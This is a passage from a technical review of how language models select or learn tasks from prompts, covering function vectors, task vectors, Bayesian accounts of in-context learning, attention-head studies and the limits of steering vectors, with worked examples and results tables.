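A function vector for translation may not be specific to one target language either. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) made vectors from English words paired with their French, German or Spanish translations. Each vector also raised correct translations into several other languages in the model's ranking of next tokens. Between six and eight of the top ten attention heads were the same for every language pair. However, the three models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and a rise from 10,000th to 5,000th place counts as a large improvement even though the translation is still far from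 being the model's answer.

### How this changes the idea of selection

These findings narrow the middle claim. A prompt can set a compact state that makes the model perform a learned task, but that state often combines a rule with an answer format, such as "antonym, in French". Opiełka and colleagues propose writing the function vector as a(f, φ), where f is the function and φ the format, because a single vector a(f) for each function doesn't fit their results. There may be no single state that every antonym prompt sets.

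The model does represent the response class more abstractly, since concept vectors group antonym prompts together across languages and question types. But this representation does little to trigger the behaviour, so the state that best matches what people mean by "antonym" differs from the state that most strongly causes the model to produce antonyms.

Whether the class of responses can be separated from the output format also depends on how the format changes. Todd and colleagues' antonym vector worked in ordinary sentences, and Luo and colleagues' vectors, taken from text, worked on images. Both kinds of test still required the model to produce a word, so they do not show that the same vector would work when the answer is a letter from a list.

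### Negation

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested whether vectors can carry two parts of understanding a negated sentence, finding the cue and finding its scope. In "I do not call customer service often", the cue is "not", and its scope is the part of the sentence it affects. They tested GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, asking for the scope in four formats. The table compares accuracy with ten demonstrations to the accuracy of a simple rule that takes everything from the cue to the end of the sentence, or just the last word if the task asks for one word.

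| How the model must give the scope | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy out the affected words | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Put brackets around them in the sentence | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Give only the last affected word | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Write a list of 0s and 1s | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% |

All four answers should rely on the same understanding of scope, so the models' ability to show it depends on the format. The researchers then extracted function vectors and task vectors and tested them without demonstrations, using only sentences the model had answered correctly with ten demonstrations. The vectors reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B for finding the cue, but between 0% and 50% for the scope. The researchers left out the list of 0s and 1s because the models could not do it at all.

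The success with cues is weaker evidence than it looks, because a vector that simply made "not" more likely could do well without carrying any general idea of negation. The data contained only three cues, "not", "no" and "n't", and always answering "not" would be right 64.7% of the time on the full test set. With ten demonstrations, the models did no better, scoring 62.0% and 64.3%.

The failures with scope also have more than one possible explanation. Copying a phrase takes several tokens, which may be too much for one vector, but the last-word format requires only one word and still worked poorly. The models also may not have formed a good representation of scope. The researchers tested each vector in the format it came from, so the failures don't show that such a representation existed and failed to transfer to another format.

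### Emotion detection across languages

The results on emotions look much more favourable. In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took function vectors from five-example prompts in one language and added them to prompts without examples in another, using English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. To make the task hard to guess, they removed the instruction and listed some colours and nations alongside the emotions. Without a function vector, Qwen3-8B often answered with a colour or nation. For "My heart dropped and I just replied 'No.'", it answered "yellow", but with a function vector it answered "fear".

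The researchers measured performance with macro-F1, a 0-to-100 score that penalizes both missed and wrongly predicted emotions and gives each emotion equal weight. On English sentences, Qwen3-8B scored 0.6 without a vector, 48.6 with a vector from English demonstrations and 50.2 with one from Spanish demonstrations. On Chinese sentences, it scored 0.0 without a vector, 42.2 with a Chinese vector and 42.7 with a Russian one. The language of the demonstrations evidently made little difference to the scores.

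But only the language of the input changed. The lists of labels and the answers stayed in English, even when the sentence was German. The vector may have carried little more than "answer with one of these English emotion words", with the model inferring the emotion from the sentence itself. Attention heads that recognise the set of permitted labels could account for much of such an effect. A stricter test would take a vector from prompts with English labels and use it where the answers are letters or German words.

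Xue and colleagues also found that emotion vectors from different languages had cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3-8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B. They interpret this as a sign of a shared representation of the task. However, Opiełka and colleagues found a mean similarity of 0.90 among function vectors that shared only the type of question, so much of the similarity between the emotion vectors could likewise come from the prompts' layout. Comparing the emotion vectors with vectors for another task in the same layout would help separate the two explanations.

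### From multiple choice to free text

The same problem arises with broader behaviours. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests contrastive activation addition, which steers a model by adding the difference between its activations on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that don't. The paper compares the method's effect on multiple-choice answers with its effect on open-ended text, which judges scored for the target behaviour.

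Steering worked as expected in free text for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The mean score was 1.35 with steering against the behaviour, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering towards it. For refusal, steering against the behaviour lowered the score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering towards it also lowered the score slightly, to 2.51. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08. A vector that works on multiple-choice questions about a disposition therefore may not control that disposition in free text.

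## How does selection differ from learning a task from examples?

Demonstrations can help a model by pointing it to a task it learned in training or by supplying a mapping it has never seen. The tasks in the previous sections were mostly familiar ones, such as antonyms, where the first explanation fits well. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a more exact account of what it means to point a model to a task.

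The best-known account comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that every training document has a hidden "concept" that determines what tends to follow what. In short biographies, for example, a name usually leads to a nationality and then an occupation. A model that predicts such text well has to infer the concept from the words so far. The prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" would trigger the same inference, and the model answers "Polish". Its prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one:

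p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

If the examples make one concept far more probable than the others, the average nearly equals that concept's prediction. Xie and colleagues call this "selecting" the concept.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model knows two tasks. Before it reads any examples, task A has a probability of 0.9 and task B has 0.1, so the odds of B are 1 to 9. Each demonstration is 20 times likelier under B. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 20 each time:

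- after one demonstration, the odds are 20 to 9, and the probability of B is 20/29, or 0.69;
- after two, the odds are 400 to 9, and the probability of B is 400/409, or 0.98.

A short cue that is 400 times as likely under B as under A would have the same effect as both demonstrations. The cue doesn't have to describe task B. It could be a phrase or web address that accompanied B in the training data much more often than it accompanied A. The strong claim could therefore be true without any unusual mechanism.

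By the same arithmetic, selecting one of a million equally likely tasks takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. One token can carry about 17 bits, so a cue of two well-chosen tokens could be enough in principle.

In this account, a prompt only shifts probability between tasks that training has already provided, so it can never teach the model a new one. A task with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, because zero multiplied by any number is zero. But if B began at one in a million, five demonstrations would still make it more likely than A.

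### Where the Bayesian account holds

Prompts don't look much like training documents. No biography goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and a model might take such jumps as evidence about the concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction still becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows, provided that for every rival concept θ

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

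The left side measures how well one example distinguishes the true concept θ* from θ, summed over the example's tokens. The right side is the error from the start of each example and the separator between examples. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet. The inputs count as evidence too, which helps explain why demonstrations with random labels can work. The proof also assumes that the true concept was one of the training concepts and that the model has fitted its training data perfectly.

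To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial language with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When the training data contained only one concept, or random transitions between tokens, the models did not learn to use examples. A four-layer transformer also failed when the prompts came from five concepts missing from its training data, so it could select a task it had been trained on but could not learn a new one from examples.

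Reordering the same four examples changed the model's accuracy by 10–40%, whereas a calculation that treated the examples as independent evidence would give the same answer in any order. In some settings the model did better with no examples than with a few, as GPT-3 did in Reynolds and McDonell's translation test. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar layout lowers accuracy when there are only a few examples.

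There is also direct evidence that large language models are not strictly Bayesian. If the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian's predictions should stay the same on average after seeing more data drawn from those predictions. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes research in which language models violated this requirement, so the Bayesian account is best treated as an approximation of what these models do.

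### Recognising a task and learning one

Large models can follow some mappings that they can't have met in training. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured this ability separately from recognition. They define task recognition as identifying the task from the inputs and the labels without using the information about which label goes with which input:

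p(y | x, pairs) = p(y | x, inputs, labels)

In task learning, a model learns how inputs map to labels from the example pairs in the prompt. The researchers compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets. The first had correct labels. The second had random labels, which allow only task recognition. In the third, they replaced the labels with digits, letters or symbols, assigned them afresh for every prompt, and removed any wording that hinted at the task.

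Scores with random labels stayed roughly flat from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and more examples didn't raise them. Even the smallest models beat chance with eight examples, by about 10 points for GPT-3 and 5 for OPT, an open family of models. Scores with abstract labels rose with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter OPT scored as well with abstract labels as with correct, ordinary ones. Scores rose less steeply for textual entailment than for sentiment, probably because entailment is harder.

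Even when a prompt uses abstract labels, the model relies mostly on what it learned in training. If a prompt marks good reviews as 1 and bad ones as 0, the model has to work out which difference between the reviews matters and then which digit goes with which side. Matching labels to categories takes one bit of information when there are two labels and log₂(6!), or about 9.5 bits, when there are six. In both cases, the ability to tell the categories apart comes from training. Pan and colleagues accept that a model may be relating the new labels to concepts it already has, in which case their "task learning" would be an advanced form of recognition.

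The two abilities may also interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that they compete during training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse performance on prompts with examples.

### The heads behind recognition and learning

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible for each ability. They define recognition more narrowly than Pan and colleagues do, as finding the set of permitted labels, such as "positive" and "negative". To score a label, a model compares its hidden state with a vector for that label. The label vectors together span a small subspace, and the researchers gave each head two scores based on it:

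recognition(a) = ‖Pa‖

learning(a) = mean over wrong labels y′ of [ a · (u_y* − u_y′) ] / ‖Pa‖

Here a is the head's output, P projects it onto the subspace, u_y is the vector for label y, and y* is the correct label. The first score measures how much of the output relates to the labels, and the second measures how much that part favours the correct label over the others.

The researchers then disabled the top 3% of heads of each kind in Llama 3 8B and averaged the results over seven datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were permitted labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10%, but accuracy fell by about 30% because the model more often chose the wrong label from the permitted ones.

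Adding the recognition heads' output to an earlier hidden state turned the state towards the label subspace, while the learning heads' output rotated it within that subspace towards the correct label.

Recognition in this sense is close to identifying the output format, because a head that pushes the model towards "positive" and "negative" indicates which words it may use. One of the paper's tests supports this reading. When the researchers replaced the labels in the demonstrations with arbitrary tokens such as 0 and 1, disabling the recognition heads found with the original labels did little harm.

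In classification, a vector built from recognition heads raised accuracy without examples to the few-shot level, while one built from learning heads had a weaker effect. Part of the success of the earlier steering vectors may therefore come from getting the model to answer with a permitted label. When the task was instead to write a film review with a given sentiment, which has no fixed list of answers, a language model graded the reviews written with the learning-head vector higher.

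The learning heads don't necessarily learn anything from the examples either. They attend mainly to the new input, and a head that favours "positive" for a good review could be applying what it learned in training. In another test, the researchers scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts and found that disabling the learning heads then had little effect. They take this as a sign that these heads rely on the pairs in the prompt. But disabling the heads would also have little effect if scrambling had already reduced accuracy to near chance.

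### Known tasks as mixtures of vectors

With natural tasks, it is hard to tell what a model has already learned. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on tasks they generated. In the simplest set, each task is a biased six-sided die, and the model predicts the next roll from the previous ones. In a second set, the model predicts numbers produced by a linear formula with unknown coefficients. In a third, each task is a Markov chain, a table giving the probability of each symbol given the symbol before it.

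The researchers define the task vector of task k as

θₖ = lim (t → ∞) ( E[hₜ | task k] − E[hₜ] )

where hₜ is the hidden state after t tokens. This is the average state in long sequences from task k, minus the average over all tasks. The definition only makes sense if the state settles down as the sequence grows, which the researchers treat as something to check.

Early in a sequence the model can't yet know which task it faces. Yan and colleagues propose that its state is then a mixture:

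hₜ ≈ μₜ + Σₖ βₜₖ θₖ + ν

where μₜ is the average state at that position and ν depends only on the current token. The weights βₜₖ are positive and add up to one. Their main claim is that each weight is approximately the Bayesian probability of the task given the sequence so far. In the worked example, the state after one demonstration would contain 0.69 of B's vector and 0.31 of A's.

The researchers could test this because they knew the true probabilities. In a middle layer of a model trained on three Markov chains, the weights explained 98% of the variation in those probabilities, compared with 16% for random vectors of the same length. The mixture formula fitted well in most layers, but in the last two layers of this model it explained only 60% and 52% of the variation in the hidden state, apparently because the state there is turning into a prediction of the next symbol.

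To test whether the weights affect the output, the researchers replaced them with random ones and compared the model's output with the correct prediction for the new mixture. The average divergence between the two, which is zero for a perfect match, fell from 0.23 to 0.06. It was 0.09 when they set the state to the single most likely task in each mixture, and 0.14 when they swapped two of the task vectors. So the model seems to blend the predictions of several tasks rather than use only one.

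In these models, a prompt gradually moves the state towards one task's vector rather than switching a function on all at once, and the output changes with the state.

### New tasks in a different part of the hidden state

Recognising a known task usually takes less evidence than learning a new one. Suppose a coin lands on heads either 90% or 10% of the time. Three heads in a row make the first possibility 729 times as likely as the second. If the coin could have any bias, estimating a 90% bias with a standard error of 5 percentage points would take 36 flips.

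Yan and colleagues trained models in conditions where a model might both select a known task and learn a new one from examples. Three common tasks made up 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of rare tasks, up to 1,024, made up the rest. They tested the models on tasks absent from training. Models trained on few rare tasks treated a new sequence as if it came from a task they knew. Models trained on many rare tasks predicted from the statistics of the sequence itself, such as how often each face of the die had come up.

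In the second group, the hidden states for new tasks were almost at right angles to the vectors of the common tasks. The researchers removed each part of the state in turn, and the table shows how much of the benefit of context was lost each time. A figure above 100% means predictions became worse than with no context.

| What the researchers removed | Loss on common tasks | Loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
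| *Dice:* common-task vectors | 211% | 12% |
| *Dice:* separate subspace | 4% | 96% |
| *Markov chains:* common-task vectors | 132% | 13% |
| *Markov chains:* separate subspace | 2% | 100% |
| *Linear regression:* common-task vectors | 84% | −1% |
| *Linear regression:* separate subspace | 3% | 85% |

Near-right angles are weak evidence of separation on their own, because two random directions in a 128-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. But removing random directions reduced performance by only 2–3%. The separation also developed during training. In the Markov model, the directions that mattered most for new tasks at first overlapped with the common-task vectors five to nine times as much as expected by chance, and the overlap fell to chance level as the model became able to handle new tasks.

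The two parts aren't fully independent. The statistics of a new chain explained 49% of the variation in where its state lay among the common-task vectors. The model evidently also represents which known tasks a new one resembles.

Adding rare tasks also left less training data for each one, and this was the main cause of the change. When the researchers kept each rare task's share of the data fixed, the model continued to retrieve known tasks even with 256 rare ones. Making the network wider only delayed the change. A model apparently comes to rely on learning from context when individual tasks appear too rarely in training for it to store them.

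### Two circuits for the same prompt

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* traces the two strategies to different circuits in a two-layer model, again using Markov chains. The retrieval circuit turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector and averages these vectors over the whole sequence:

φₙ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

The average φₙ is the task vector. A later feed-forward network combines it with the current symbol and uses chains stored in its weights to produce the probabilities for the next symbol. The other circuit is a form of induction head that averages what followed every earlier occurrence of the current symbol, so it works for chains the model was not trained on.

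The number of chains in training determined which circuit the model ended up with. Below about 94, it memorised the chains. Between about 94 and an estimated 7,000, it first learned the general circuit, then switched to memorising after enough training. Above 7,000, it should keep the general circuit indefinitely, mainly because the later network can't decode that many separate chains.

The lower threshold depends on how quickly the circuits form relative to each other. Slowing the training of the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the model the identity of each chain, which speeds up memorising, raised it tenfold. Whether a model selects or learns can therefore depend on which circuit forms first.

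A task vector can also support learning. The researchers trained a reduced model with only the retrieval circuit on a very large number of chains. When the vector had room for about 100 numbers, enough for the whole table of a ten-symbol chain, the model predicted unseen chains well, so the vector must have carried the new chain's statistics. Finding a compact state that makes a model perform a task therefore doesn't prove that the model had stored the task, without testing what the state contains. In the full model's retrieval circuit, the vectors seemed to encode the probabilities of the known chains rather than the table itself.

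Language models may use both strategies at once. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) had models follow random walks that mixed two competing networks of connected points. A model could infer the overall structure or copy recent steps, and the researchers report that neither is a sufficient explanation alone. At intermediate mixtures, the hidden states represented both structures at the same time, in perpendicular subspaces.

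### Twelve pretrained models

Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using Todd and colleagues' word tasks. They computed a vector for each task from prompts with 20 demonstrations. Then they expressed the states from new prompts as mixtures of five of these vectors and checked whether the largest weight belonged to the right task.

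After one demonstration, this worked 18–32% of the time, about as often as guessing among five tasks. After four demonstrations it worked at least 97% of the time, and after 20 it always did. By then the correct task's weight averaged 0.94–0.96. This resembles the rising probabilities in the worked example, although nobody knows the true Bayesian probabilities for such tasks. Li and colleagues' classifier results suggest that the state may already contain information about the task after one demonstration, but it has not yet moved far towards its final direction.

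For comparison, the researchers used unnatural tasks, such as giving a word's first letter, writing the word twice or spelling the answer backwards. Qwen2.5-7B could do some of these from the examples. It doubled words correctly 73% of the time, more often than it gave the right antonym (60%). Yet the states for these tasks never came close to any task vector, and their largest weight was only 0.37–0.51. In 11 of the 12 models, the states lay almost entirely outside the space of the familiar tasks.

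This is weaker evidence for a second mode of inference than the results from the small models. The researchers derived the space from 12 chosen tasks, so a familiar task that wasn't among them might also fall outside the space. A model trained on code may also have already learned to double a word or take its first letter. The researchers didn't intervene on the pretrained models' states, and they describe this evidence as observational.

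The exception was Gemma 3 4B, in which familiar and unnatural tasks were not clearly separated. Its states share a large component whatever the input, so even ordinary prose seemed to lie partly in the space of the tasks. It also had the highest typical accuracy of the 12 models on the familiar tasks, so a model can evidently do well on them without showing this pattern.

### A task that has no task vector

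The account does not hold for a fourth set of artificial tasks. Each task is one of the 16,796 balanced strings of 20 brackets (a shorter example is "(()())"), and the model reads it one bracket at a time with random digits scattered in between. A small transformer learned to predict these sequences almost as well as possible, but its hidden state never settled into a fixed vector for each string.

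With dice, the identity of the task and the latest roll predict most of the hidden state. With brackets, the string's identity and the last three brackets left nearly all of the variation in the hidden state unexplained at points where the next bracket depended on one much earlier. The number of brackets still open left 58–84% unexplained. The full sequence of brackets so far left only about 3% unexplained, so the hidden state reflected the model's exact place in the string.

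Yan and colleagues also trained models on chains in which each symbol depends on up to ten previous ones. The change from retrieval to learning still occurred, and the hidden states were again mostly predictable from the task and the relevant window of recent symbols, so the length of the memory isn't the problem in itself. The brackets have no such window, because the distance back to the matching bracket varies. Counting the colours in a list may be difficult for a similar reason. Li and colleagues' transplants recovered less than half of the models' accuracy on that task.

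### A circuit that works before the model does

If examples select a function that already exists, its parts should be present even when the model gives wrong answers. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tested this with two patterns, ABA and ABB. An ABA example might be "lamp, river, lamp". The model then has to complete "stone, green" with "stone" if the pattern is ABA, or "green" if it is ABB. The words are arbitrary, so the model can't rely on their meanings.

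*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* had already described heads for three stages of this task. The first group converts words into variables such as A and B, the second predicts the next variable in the pattern, and the third retrieves the word that variable stands for. Wessel followed these heads in Gemma 2 2B as the number of examples increased. On ABA, the model's accuracy was 17% with one example, 93% with four and 99% with ten.

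The attention heads that mattered with ten examples were largely the ones that already mattered with one. Their effects grew by up to a factor of eight, and no stage appeared suddenly. Llama 3.1 8B showed much the same pattern, but the ranking of the leading heads was less stable in Qwen3 4B.

Wessel then copied the heads' outputs from a prompt with ten examples into prompts with fewer. With one example, accuracy on ABA rose from 17% to 88%. With no examples, the model saw only the two words it had to continue. Copying the outputs of 16 of its 208 heads into this prompt raised accuracy from 1% to 56%, while copying the outputs of random heads left accuracy below 1%. The same two words led to the first or the second answer depending on which rule the ten examples had followed.

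Some of that rise to 56% may come from copying the answer, because the two prompts ended with the same two words. The retrieval heads alone raised accuracy to 18%. A stricter test used only the heads for the middle stage, taken from a prompt with entirely different words. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy with no examples was then 36%, close to the 39% with matching words. In Gemma, the effect with different words was about 73% as large as with matching words.

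A function vector avoids the problem because it is an average over many prompts with different answers. Wessel built one for each rule, multiplied it by 25 and added it to the hidden state. On ABA, accuracy with no examples rose from 1% to 86%. When Wessel disabled the retrieval heads, accuracy fell to 13%. The vector indicated which rule to follow, but the model still needed the rest of the circuit to find the word.

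The examples in this task supply very little information, because choosing between ABA and ABB takes one bit. The ability to treat words as variables and repeat the right one must come from training, even though the model has probably never seen most of these word combinations. The examples therefore select a general procedure, and the prompt still has to supply the words it works on. Wessel found similar growth in the same kinds of heads on letter puzzles, such as changing "d e f" the way "a b c" becomes "a b d". However, both tasks are simple, and the largest model had only 8 billion parameters.

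## What can a single vector or a fixed prefix not bring about?

With ten demonstrations such as "a → A" and "B → b", Llama-7B can switch letters to the opposite case. With only a task vector made from such demonstrations, it tends to name the right letter but gets the case right only about half the time. This failure counts against the middle claim, because the vector doesn't reproduce the prompt's effect. The behaviour is still latent in the model, since the prompt elicits it. If no prompt can elicit a behaviour, the model may not have it at all.

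### A task vector as one blended demonstration

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an injected task vector works like a single demonstration made from a weighted blend of the original ones. If the originals were "hot → cold" and "big → small", the blend's input would mix "hot" and "big", and its output would mix "cold" and "small". This fits the earlier finding that the function vector for a whole prompt is close to a weighted sum of the vectors for its examples.

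They work out the consequences for transformers with linear attention, a simplified form that is easier to analyse. Each input is a vector x, each output is y = Wx, and the model has to infer the matrix W from n demonstrations. The best one-layer model uses an estimate proportional to

W′ = y₁x₁ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

and answers a new query x with W′x. If x̄ and ȳ are the blended input and output, a single blended demonstration leaves only one term:

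W′ = ȳx̄ᵀ

Every answer is then a multiple of ȳ, so all the answers lie on one line. A matrix of this kind has rank one.

A rank-one map cannot reproduce the identity map in two dimensions, which returns every input unchanged. The demonstrations (1,0) → (1,0) and (0,1) → (0,1) add up to the correct matrix. A rank-one map can also send (1,0) to itself, but then all its outputs lie on the line through the origin and (1,0), so it must send (0,1) to a point on that line, such as (0,0) or (2,0), rather than to itself. A rank-one map that blends the two demonstrations equally gets both inputs wrong, sending each to (1,1).

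Dong and colleagues also prove that a rank-one map can swap two vectors, x and y, only if y = x or y = −x. All outputs of a rank-one map lie on one line, so y must equal cx for some number c. Applying the map twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is 1 or −1.

### Tasks that run in both directions

To test this prediction, they combined familiar tasks with their inverses. The table shows some of their results for Llama-7B with ten demonstrations.

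| Task | Few-shot prompt | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 100% | 91% |
| Upper case to lower case | 100% | 99% |
| Both directions mixed | 100% | 55% |
| English to Spanish | 92% | 88% |
| Spanish to English | 89% | 75% |
| Both directions mixed | 64% | 43% |
| Copy a letter | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms | 83% | 73% |

Letters are the clearest case because few-shot prompting still worked perfectly when the directions were mixed. In translation, mixing the directions also made the demonstrations much less effective.

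Dong and colleagues regard copying and antonyms as the two exceptions their proof allows, y = x and y = −x, but the proof concerns a single pair. A rank-one matrix can't copy 26 letters whose vectors point in different directions, because all its outputs lie on one line. It couldn't convert them all to upper case either, yet with the vector the model did so 91% of the time. The later layers of a real model must therefore do more than apply a blended matrix. They probably apply a learned function that the vector switches on, as the middle claim proposes.

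A less exact version of the conjecture still explains the failure. A vector that averages "a → A" with "B → b" can lose the information about which case conversion applies to which input. The model would then be able to determine the correct letter but not its case.

Results from Llama-13B are also mixed. A task vector often works better than the single demonstration it is supposed to resemble. On grammatical tasks such as forming plurals, the vector alone gave 85% accuracy, compared with 56% for one demonstration. Inserting a separate vector at every arrow in a four-example prompt gave 72.5% accuracy on two-way tasks, compared with 70.4% with a vector only at the last arrow and 67.2% with no vectors. The conjecture predicts that accuracy will improve, but the improvement is small.

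### Why the right vector depends on the query

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, derive a limitation that applies to ordinary attention heads. A head gives each token i a score sᵢ and outputs a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors vᵢ:

u = Σ exp(sᵢ)vᵢ / Z, where Z = Σ exp(sᵢ)

Let Z′ be the sum of exp(sᵢ) over all tokens outside the demonstrations. If the head ignored the demonstrations, its output would be

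u′ = Σ exp(sᵢ)vᵢ / Z′, summed over the other tokens only

The full output contains the same terms, but divided by Z instead of Z′, so together they contribute (Z′/Z)u′. If w stands for Z′/Z and b for the part that comes from the demonstrations, then

u = w·u′ + b

Here w is the share of the head's attention that remains for the rest of the prompt. Demonstrations therefore add something to the head's output and also shrink what was already there. The total change is

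u − u′ = b − (1 − w)u′

which depends on u′ and therefore on the query. Suppose that w is 0.25 and b is (0,6). For a query with u′ = (4,0), the demonstrations change the output to (1,6), a shift of (−3,6). For a query with u′ = (0,4), they change it to (0,7), a shift of (0,3). No fixed vector can produce both shifts. Adding b alone leaves out the scaling by w.

The formula is exact for one head and one query. But u′ is not quite the output the head would have in a prompt without demonstrations, because in higher layers the query's tokens already carry some information from the demonstrations. Since w and b also vary between queries, Xiong and colleagues make a reusable "task operator" by averaging them over several prompts for every head, then applying the averages throughout a prompt that contains only the query.

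### Upper case, reversed lists and duplicates

The table compares methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The few-shot prompts had eight demonstrations, and GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems.

| Task | Query only | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert to upper case | 0% | 88% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse a list | 0% | 6% | 6% | 52% | 48% |
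| Remove duplicates | 0% | 2% | 2% | 28% | 38% |
| GSM8K | 38% | 41% | 42% | 76% | 80% |

The operator's lead over few-shot prompting on reversal is only 4 of 128 test items. The other gaps are much larger, but they vary between models. Qwen3-8B removed duplicates correctly 57% of the time with a function vector, 66% with the operator and 77% with the demonstrations. A single vector can therefore produce this behaviour at least some of the time.

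The operator also acts in many more places than a vector does, and this, rather than the scaling, could explain its success. Xiong and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B by limiting the operator to the tokens in the fixed template around the query, in the query itself, or in the output as the model generates it.

| Where the operator acts | Upper case | Reverse | Remove duplicates | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
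| Template only | 100% | 8% | 9% | 80% |
| Template and query | 100% | 18% | 2% | 77% |
| Template and output | 100% | 9% | 11% | 85% |
| All three | 100% | 39% | 17% | 86% |

Converting to upper case needs only the template, where task vectors also act. Reversing a list also depends on the query and the output. When the operator acted only on the template, with both its scaling and its added part, it reached 8% on reversal, compared with 2% for a task vector in the same model. Most of the operator's advantage on this task must therefore come from acting at more positions.

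When the researchers removed either w or b from the template-only operator, accuracy fell to zero on upper case, reversal, duplicates, translation and grammatical tasks. They conclude that the two parts work only together. But a function vector, which involves no scaling, scored 95% on upper case in this model. The drop to zero may therefore come partly from adding imperfect averages to every head in every layer at once.

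The operator is also much larger than a task vector, with about 132,000 numbers per position in Llama-3.1-8B compared with 4,096. Many of these numbers seem to matter little. The important ones for upper case were mostly at template tokens in certain layers, while those for reversal were more spread out. For harder tasks, a stored internal state can reproduce much of a prompt's effect, but it may have to cover many layers and positions.

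### Tasks with several parts

The tasks in most vector studies are short and have one right answer. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) built a more varied collection, QuiteAFew, of 3,096 tasks with at least 30 input-output pairs each. They tested Llama-3-8B and had a language model grade each answer from 0 to 10 for format and correctness.

Task vectors worked best around layer 15, but even there the average correctness score stayed below 3 on a sample of 1,000 tasks. Format scores were consistently higher. A vector could make the model translate a sentence into French, or turn "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water." But it couldn't make the model sort "Banana, Pen, Shark" by type. With demonstrations, the model labelled each item, but with the vector it only listed the words in different orders.

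Tikhonov and colleagues suspected that such tasks need several vectors because they have several parts. They tested this by having a language model turn descriptions of cars into records of colour, city and car model. In one condition, they injected a single vector at the arrow before the record. In another, they injected a separate state at each step, taken from the matching point in a demonstrated record. The table shows the average probability of the correct next token.

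| Next token | No vector | One vector | Separate vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The label "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The label "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The comparison favours the separate vectors because each acted immediately before the token it was meant to influence. The single vector acted before the record's opening bracket, whose probability the researchers didn't report. But the separate vectors came from another car's record, so the model still had to find the right colour or city in the description. They seem to carry instructions such as "the colour comes next", much like the states that Li and colleagues found at the commas between operations. The model also lost much of its accuracy on the counting tasks with a single vector,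 even though their answers are short, so the number of parts in the answer can't be the only obstacle.

### How an instruction rearranges hidden states

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, took a different approach. They measured how a prompt changes a model's hidden states across many inputs and how much of that change a vector could produce. They used six open models of up to about 8 billion parameters, three of which also accept images. In one test, language models read 1,920 stories with the question "What topic is this text about?" and again with "What emotion does this text express?" This gave two hidden states for each story, both at the last token of the prompt. The researchers fitted a single transformation to turn all the topic states into emotion states, and tested it on stories they had not used to fit it.

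They tried five kinds of transformation, each more flexible than the one before:

- translation, which adds the same vector to every state;
- rotation or reflection, with the same scaling in every direction;
- rotation or reflection, with a different scaling along each axis;
- an affine transformation, which multiplies the state by any matrix and adds a vector;
- a nonlinear transformation, fitted with a small neural network.

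Translation, which is what a steering vector does, explained the largest share of the change. But it leaves the difference between any two states unchanged, since

(x + b) − (y + b) = x − y

The topic question may place a sad story about work next to a happy one about work, while the emotion question tends to group stories by emotion. Translation and rotation with uniform scaling can't produce this regrouping, because they preserve the order of all the distances between stories. Affine transformations were the simplest tested transformations to come close to the new grouping, and nonlinear ones added a smaller improvement.

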